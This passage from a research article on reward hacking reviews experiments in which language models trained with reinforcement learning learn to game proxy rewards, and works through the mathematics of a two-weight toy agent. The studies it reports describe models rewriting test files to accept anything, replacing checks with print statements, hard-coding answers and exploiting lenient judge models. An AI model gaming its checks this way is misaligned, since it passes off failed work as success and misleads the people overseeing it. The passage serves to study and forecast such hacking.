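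Some experiments raise q on purpose. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model knowledge of reward hacks, through extra training documents or its prompt, and then trained it in programming environments from the company's production runs. The model learned to hack and also became misaligned in other ways. The experiment is good evidence about what can follow from hacking, but it can't show how soon a model without that knowledge would have found the hacks.

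Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such prior knowledge in *Countdown-Code*. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target value, and received one file for the answer and another containing the test. A model could earn the proxy reward by finding a correct expression, changing the problem, or rewriting the test to accept anything. Of eight ready-made models trained directly with GRPO, only two learned to hack.

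The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had resisted on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them, or fewer than 200. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began, but two of them later hacked in 80–90% of cases at their peak. Two others stayed below 20%, and one, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly hacked at all, so a few examples of cheating did not guarantee hacking.

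In a separate experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Across three small models, hacking began later with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%. The cheating examples also affected which hack appeared. A model fine-tuned on them rewrote the test in nearly all its hacks, while one that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number.

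Prime Intellect's single-word experiments provide the most direct comparison between q and the speed of hacking. The researchers chose a word, measured how often the model used it in forest stories before training, and then secretly rewarded the model for using it. Each training step had 128 samples.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
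| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The data don't establish the company's conclusion that no hack is too rare for training to find, because even "Tuesday" should turn up about once in every five steps. All the published shares match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which suggests that the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story. If so, the true share could be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.87%.

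The same reward for a hack can also take effect at different speeds. In another set of runs, a hidden reward favored the word "silver", and the model also had to follow visible instructions such as using no commas. "Silver" appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the visible task was practically impossible, and after 47 steps when the task was so easy that the model had nothing left to learn. When the model could gradually improve at the visible task, "silver" took 58 or 77 steps to reach the same level. These results are consistent with how advantages are calculated, since an honest answer competes with a hack only if some honest answers score better than others.

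As the word spread, the differences in hidden reward within each group peaked within two steps of when half the answers contained it, which is the point where a yes-or-no reward varies most. Once nearly every answer hacks, the rewards within each group become uniform again and training stops reinforcing the hack, but the model keeps using it.

Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per prompt in programming could make hacking start earlier, consistent with the formula for K samples. Starting with the easiest problems also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. They suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks.

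Frequent attempts don't always mean a high q. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models tried to rewrite the test function in a large fraction of their answers from the first step. Honest solving then replaced most of these attempts. Later, the models went back to rewriting the test function and succeeded by replacing its checks with print statements. An estimate of q should therefore count hacks that earn reward and record failed attempts separately.

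The value of q also depends on the environment and the prompt. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack in its programming tasks unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, by contrast, a model from the same family learned to overwrite its tests. A low q in one setting is therefore weak evidence that q is low in another.

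### Whether reinforcement learning only amplifies

If reinforcement learning could only strengthen what a model already does, designers could look for hacks by sampling the starting model many times. Researchers have debated whether training can also create new abilities, mostly using mathematics and programming problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

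Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers on a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 problems, the original model had produced at least one sound solution. The original model also gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model. They concluded that training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, while copying a stronger model's reasoning can add them.

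In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) allowed far more attempts, up to 16,384 per problem on some tasks. On hard graph-colouring problems, training raised the success rate for a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. Across all the benchmarks, one trained model solved 48 problems that the original never had, but failed to solve 175 that the original had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a small scale. A model got 29 problems right only after training, but the original model solved all of them within 64 samples.

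Researchers responding to Yue and colleagues have looked for tasks on which the original model has no success to amplify. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming puzzle with its own syntax. A four-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each problem. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every group of attempts contained only failures. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after about 100 steps they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. Fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about another 450 steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

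Partial credit worked like the intermediate terms of a staircase function and made complete solutions likely enough to appear in samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) achieves a similar effect by giving a model a little guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of its ability. Some groups of samples then contain both successes and failures, so GRPO can reinforce the successes.

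*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested the role of rare successes more directly. Three small models learned to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that combined the two, given 64 attempts at each problem. GRPO then failed to improve two of the models but raised the third, Gemma, to a success rate of 48%.

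Before training, Gemma solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the 6 only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, 9,600 attempts on the test problems would produce no successes about 64% of the time, so its zero on the test was unsurprising. Adding 100 examples of combined operations to the fine-tuning data gave the other two models some successes as well, and GRPO then improved both substantially.

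Researchers still disagree about how new skills arise. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has to solve unfamiliar problems. But in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), GRPO's advantage on combined tasks was 2.1 percentage points at 64 samples and had disappeared by 512. Much of the disagreement comes from treating "not seen in k samples" as "absent". The two sides agree on what GRPO needs, because in both sets of experiments training stalls when complete successes are too rare and nothing rewards partial ones.

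The stall is also specific to methods that explore by sampling answers. Qiu and colleagues report that ES, which explores by changing the weights, raised a small model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 0.1% to 14.4%, while GRPO, which samples answers, reached at most 0.5%.

The amplification view is reassuring about reward hacking only if nothing during training leads the model to successful hacks that it did not sample at the start. Partial credit can lead it to a hack as well as to an honest solution, for example when the reward counts each test that a tampered program passes. Many hacks are also much easier to find by chance than a solution to a new kind of puzzle.

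### What an estimate made before training can forecast

If testers draw n answers from the starting model and find no hacks, they can be 95% confident that q, the probability that an answer is a hack, is below about 3/n. For 100,000 answers, that limit is 0.003%.

A run of 1,000 steps with 16,000 samples each draws 16 million answers, and about 480 of them would still be hacks if q were at the limit. For the whole run to have at most a 5% chance of containing even one hack, q would have to be below about 0.0000003%. Showing this by plain sampling would take more than 900 million clean answers, nearly 60 times as many as the run itself draws.

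EleutherAI tried to estimate low hack rates with less computation. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to a hack, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words on its own. They tested this on a model that was learning to hack through supervised fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning. At the first checkpoint, the method gave a hack rate of about 3 in a billion, while plain sampling gave about 3 in 10,000, based on only two hacks.

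The method failed because the early hacks were accidental. The model was trying to solve the problem and happened to write code that fooled the checker. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning for 35 of 56 hacks contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". Later in training, the reasoning for most hacks did contain such words. A search for deliberate cheating can therefore miss the accidental hacks that training reinforces first.

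The trend in these estimates was more useful than their level. From the first two or three checkpoints, it correctly separated the kinds of hack that would become common from those that wouldn't. The test was easy, though, since most of the negative cases came from models that had trained on unrelated data.

A good estimate of q is enough to predict roughly when the first known hack will appear, as long as q stays constant until then. Predicting when hacks will dominate also requires knowing how well they compete with honest answers and how reinforcement spreads between prompts. Deng and colleagues' simulator learns both from earlier runs. After being fitted to ten runs of a small model, it predicted the typical step at which half of a larger model's answers would be hacks, with an error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict others with the same settings gave an error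 of 23.5%.

The simulator also helped to choose training orders that delayed this point by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. But the simulator needs earlier runs on the same set of prompts and a detector that recognises the hack, so it can't forecast a hack that nobody has seen.

Measurements during training can give a later warning of hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) repeatedly measures what a model has learned about the flaws in its proxy reward. On average, this measure crossed its warning level near step 124, and hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% near step 164. The measure also predicted later hacking among checkpoints that still hacked rarely, so it added information beyond the current value of q.

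## A two-weight policy worked through with both sets of tools

With only two weights, we can count every policy by hand and solve the equations of training. The constructed example below reduces the boat race to two kinds of tile. Nobody has trained an agent on it, so it can show how the biologists' measures disagree with the results of gradient training, but not how often they do so in practice.

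The agent sees s = 0 on an ordinary tile and s = 1 on an arrow tile. It goes forward if ws + b is above zero and back otherwise, where w and b are its weights. The honest policy is to go forward on both kinds of tile. The hack is to go forward from an ordinary tile and back from an arrow tile, so that the agent crosses the same arrow again and again.

### Counting the nine settings

Suppose first that each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1. On an ordinary tile only b matters, and on an arrow tile only the sum w + b does.

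| | w = −1 | w = 0 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | Hack | Honest | Honest |
| b = 0 | Always back | Always back | Reverse |
| b = −1 | Always back | Always back | Always back |

The reverse policy goes back from ordinary tiles and forward from arrow tiles. Two settings are neighbours if they differ by one step in one weight. Each policy's settings then form a single neutral component.

| Policy | Settings | Bordering policies | Evolvability |
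|---|---|---|---|
| Always back | 5 | Honest, hack, reverse | 3 |
| Honest | 2 | Always back, hack, reverse | 3 |
| Hack | 1 | Always back, honest | 2 |
| Reverse | 1 | Always back, honest | 2 |

If each policy has a random fitness, a component with evolvability e is a peak with probability 1/(e + 1). The expected number of peaks is

1/4 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 7/6

and the expected ruggedness, which weights each component by its size, is

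(5/4 + 2/4 + 1/3 + 1/3)/9 = 29/108

or about 27%.

Listing the possible rankings confirms the first figure. The hack and the reverse policy are the only pair that do not border each other, so there are two peaks exactly when these two are the fittest. That happens in 4 of the 24 rankings. The other 20 have one peak, so the average is 28/24 = 7/6 peaks. An accessible path to the fittest policy is missing only if there are two peaks and the start is on the lower one. Navigability from a randomly chosen setting is therefore 1 − (1/6 × 1/9) = 53/54, or about 98%.

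### Using the proxy reward as fitness

When the proxy return is 1 for the honest policy, 1 + g for the hack (with g > 0), and 0 for the other two policies, the hack becomes the only peak. The six settings with zero return are all connected, so an agent can move among them without lowering its return until it reaches w = −1, b = 0, and then step up to the hack. From the honest settings, it can lower w one step at a time, which raises the return from 1 to 1 + g. Every setting therefore has a path to the hack along which the return never falls, and the shortest such path takes at most four steps.

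A blind search usually finds the honest policy first. Suppose each attempt changes one weight by one step at random, and the change is undone if it leaves the grid or lowers the return. Starting from w = b = 0, the search reaches the honest policy first with probability 14/19 (about 74%) and the hack first with probability 5/19. These odds don't depend on g, because the extra return has no effect until the search tries the hack. This is a small example of the "arrival of the frequent". The search then stays at the honest policy for only 8 to 12 attempts on average, depending on which of the policy's two settings it is at.

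The graph of components that Srivastava and colleagues use isn't enough by itself to determine such odds. For a gradient method, the odds also depend on how the return changes between the nine settings.

### A smooth version of the same policy

Let w and b take any value, and let the agent choose at random. It goes forward from an ordinary tile with probability p₀ and from an arrow tile with probability p₁:

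p₀ = sigmoid(b), p₁ = sigmoid(w + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. The number that goes into it is called a logit. Let the proxy return be

J = p₀(1 + g(1 − p₁))

and the true return p₀p₁. When the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, J matches the returns assigned to the four policies above.

From any setting of the weights, there is still a path of rising proxy return towards the hack. Raising b and lowering w by the same amount increases p₀ and leaves p₁ unchanged. Lowering w alone then reduces p₁, and both changes raise J.

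The gradient takes a different route. Its two parts are

∂J/∂w = −g p₀p₁(1 − p₁)

∂J/∂b = p₀(1 − p₀)(1 + g(1 − p₁)) − g p₀p₁(1 − p₁)

At w = b = 0 with g = 1, both probabilities are one half and the gradient is (−0.125, 0.25). The logit for the arrow tile is w + b, so it rises at a rate of 0.125. Forward moves on the arrow tile therefore become more likely at first, although the hack earns twice the reward of the honest policy. In general, the rate is 0.25 − 0.125g, so p₁ falls from the outset only if g is above 2, meaning the hack earns more than three times the reward of the honest policy.

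This happens because both kinds of tile share b. Going forward from ordinary tiles earns reward under either policy, so training raises b, which also makes the agent go forward from arrow tiles.

The effect wears off as p₀ approaches 1. Time here is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size, with very small steps. In a numerical solution for g = 1, p₁ rises from 50% to about 55% at time 3.4, returns to 50% by time 6.8, and drops below 10% at around time 33. The true return climbs from 0.25 to 0.38 shortly after time 5, then declines and stays below 0.25 from about time 14. The proxy return rises throughout. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives a condition for correctness to fall while an automatic checker's reward rises, and notes that the condition can hold at one time and fail at another. In this example, the condition fails early in training and holds later, so a short trial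 run would look reassuring.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analysed a similar example in *Ray Interference*. Their agent faces two situations that call for opposite actions, and its policy has a separate weight for each situation plus one shared weight. They derived the exact equations for policy-gradient training and found regions where improvement in one situation makes the other worse. Training then nearly stops before the agent starts improving in the second situation. If training starts close to the point where the agent gets both situations wrong, and all directions from that point are equally likely, the chance of starting in such a region is over 50%.

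The slowdown occurs only when the policy has the shared weight and the agent generates its own training data. It disappeared when Schaul and colleagues trained the same policy on correct answers, or on data from an agent that acted uniformly at random. The hack also requires opposite actions on the two tiles. The gradients of p₀ and 1 − p₁ have a cosine similarity of about −0.71, which is a stronger conflict than the −0.5 in their model.

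### How long an honest policy lasts

To separate the effect of rarity from that of the shared weight, give the arrow tile its own logit u, so that p₁ = sigmoid(u), and hold p₀ fixed. Write x for 1 − p₁, the chance of stepping back from an arrow tile. The gradient for u is −g p₀x(1 − x). A change in u changes x by −x(1 − x) times as much, so

dx/dt = g p₀x²(1 − x)²

One factor of x is there because the agent rarely tries the hack, and the other because a sigmoid is nearly flat close to its limits. While x is small, the equation is approximately dx/dt = g p₀x², which means that 1/x falls at the constant rate g p₀. The time until the agent steps back half the time is therefore about

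1/(g p₀x)

With g = 1 and p₀ close to 1, the time is about 100 units for x = 0.01 and a million for x = 0.000001. Without the approximation, the times are 108 and 1,000,027. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* uses similar reciprocals to analyse training that shifts weight among any number of fixed policies.

The agent shows almost no sign of the hack for most of the longer wait. After 990,000 units, it still steps back only about once in 10,000 visits to an arrow tile. A budget of a million steps of size 0.1 covers 100,000 units, which is enough to reach the hack from x = 0.01 but not from x = 0.000001. Yet both starting points are honest policies, and the same non-falling path leads from each to the hack.

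Natural policy gradient, which follows the replicator equation, avoids nearly all of this wait. It lowers u at the constant rate g p₀, so it takes 4.6 units from x = 0.01 and 13.8 from x = 0.000001.

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes the same bottleneck for any number of actions, and a trap that needs at least three. In the trap, actions worse than the current favourite lower the average reward, so the favourite's reward is above average and training strengthens it further. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, ordinary policy gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to escape. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), training from a bad start stayed near an inferior action for about eight million iterations.

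Restoring the shared weight creates a similar trap with only two actions per tile. Let ε = 1 − p₀ be the chance of going back from an ordinary tile, and let r = x/ε. When x and ε are both small,

dε/dt ≈ −ε²(1 − gr) and dr/dt ≈ gr²ε

Solving these together gives an escape time of roughly (gx/ε²) × exp(ε/(gx)) when x is much smaller than gε. For g = 1, ε = 0.01 and x = 0.001, that is over 200,000 units, compared with about 1,000 for separate logits. Training first corrects the remaining mistakes on ordinary tiles. This raises b and cuts the chance of stepping back from an arrow tile to below one in 100,000 before that chance starts to grow.

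An honest policy that earns a middling proxy return can thus delay training from reaching a hack. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a harmful version of this delay, in which training stalls near a bad answer because a faulty reward gives it a mediocre score. In this example, the stall helps the designers because it postpones the hack.

Designers often shorten such stalls by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. With a bonus of strength τ, the factor g p₀ in the escape equation becomes g p₀ + τ ln((1 − x)/x). At x = 0.000001 and τ = 0.2, the escape starts about 3.8 times as fast. The bonus probably helps more by keeping x from becoming that small. Leike and colleagues used an entropy bonus for A2C in the boat race and did not reduce it during training, so their agents had more chance to keep trying both directions than the agent in this example.

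### The same timing in a language model

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a similar rule in GRPO runs that trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the only judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a single opening brace. For each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, the researchers measured how often the starting model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Exposure, their term for the expected number of rewarded hacks per step, is the product of these two rates and the number of samples per step.

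At least one kind of hack took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first to take hold was the kind with the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, and the kind the judge accepted most often in only six. On a log-log scale, the step at which the first hack took hold fell with exposure at a slope of −1.03, close to the −1 expected if the step is inversely proportional to exposure.

The fit doesn't test very long waits, because Lyu and colleagues put the hacks into the fine-tuning data, which the original model almost never produced, and every takeover came within 300 steps. No hack took hold on easy problems, even at exposures well above the minimum that was enough on hard problems. A rewarded hack had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems, where fewer of the other answers earned reward. The corresponding quantity in the constructed example is g, which measures how much better the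 hack scores. The wait depends on g as well as on how often the agent tries the hack.

In six runs, a second hack became established after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second hack more often than the first. When the two-weight agent starts at w = b = 0, the higher-reward behaviour also becomes dominant later.

In one of Deng and colleagues' programming environments, incorrect programs that passed only the visible tests were relatively common and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated training. A model with a single hack and a single x leaves out how reinforcement on one problem spreads to others.

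### What the counts got right and what they missed

The counts correctly showed that the hack is the only peak and that a path that never falls leads to it from every setting. The blind search also correctly predicted that the agent would lean towards honest behaviour first. But the search took 8 to 12 attempts to get from the honest policy to the hack, while gradient training can take a hundred units or a million. That wait depends on differences in x, which are lost in the grid because every policy that usually goes forward on both tiles counts as the same phenotype.

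Some of the counts also depend on the grid. If w and b are drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero, and each policy is classified by its likelier action on each tile, the honest policy has a frequency of 3/8 and the hack 1/8, compared with 2/9 and 1/9 on the grid. In this continuous space, the honest and always-back policies touch only at w = b = 0. If that contact is not counted, every policy borders two others, the expected number of peaks rises from 7/6 on the grid to 4/3, and the expected ruggedness rises from 27% to 33%.

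Solving the training equations doesn't guarantee the right answer for the real boat race either. In that race, the hack and the honest policy earn the same reward, so g = 0. Starting from w = b = 0, the two-weight agent would raise b, leave w alone and become honest. But both of the algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained learned to dither. One likely reason is that their agents choose between up, down, left and right, so going forward is a different action on each side of the track. Learning to go forward on one tile need not help on the next, whereas in the two-weight agent it helps automatically because the tiles share the weight b.
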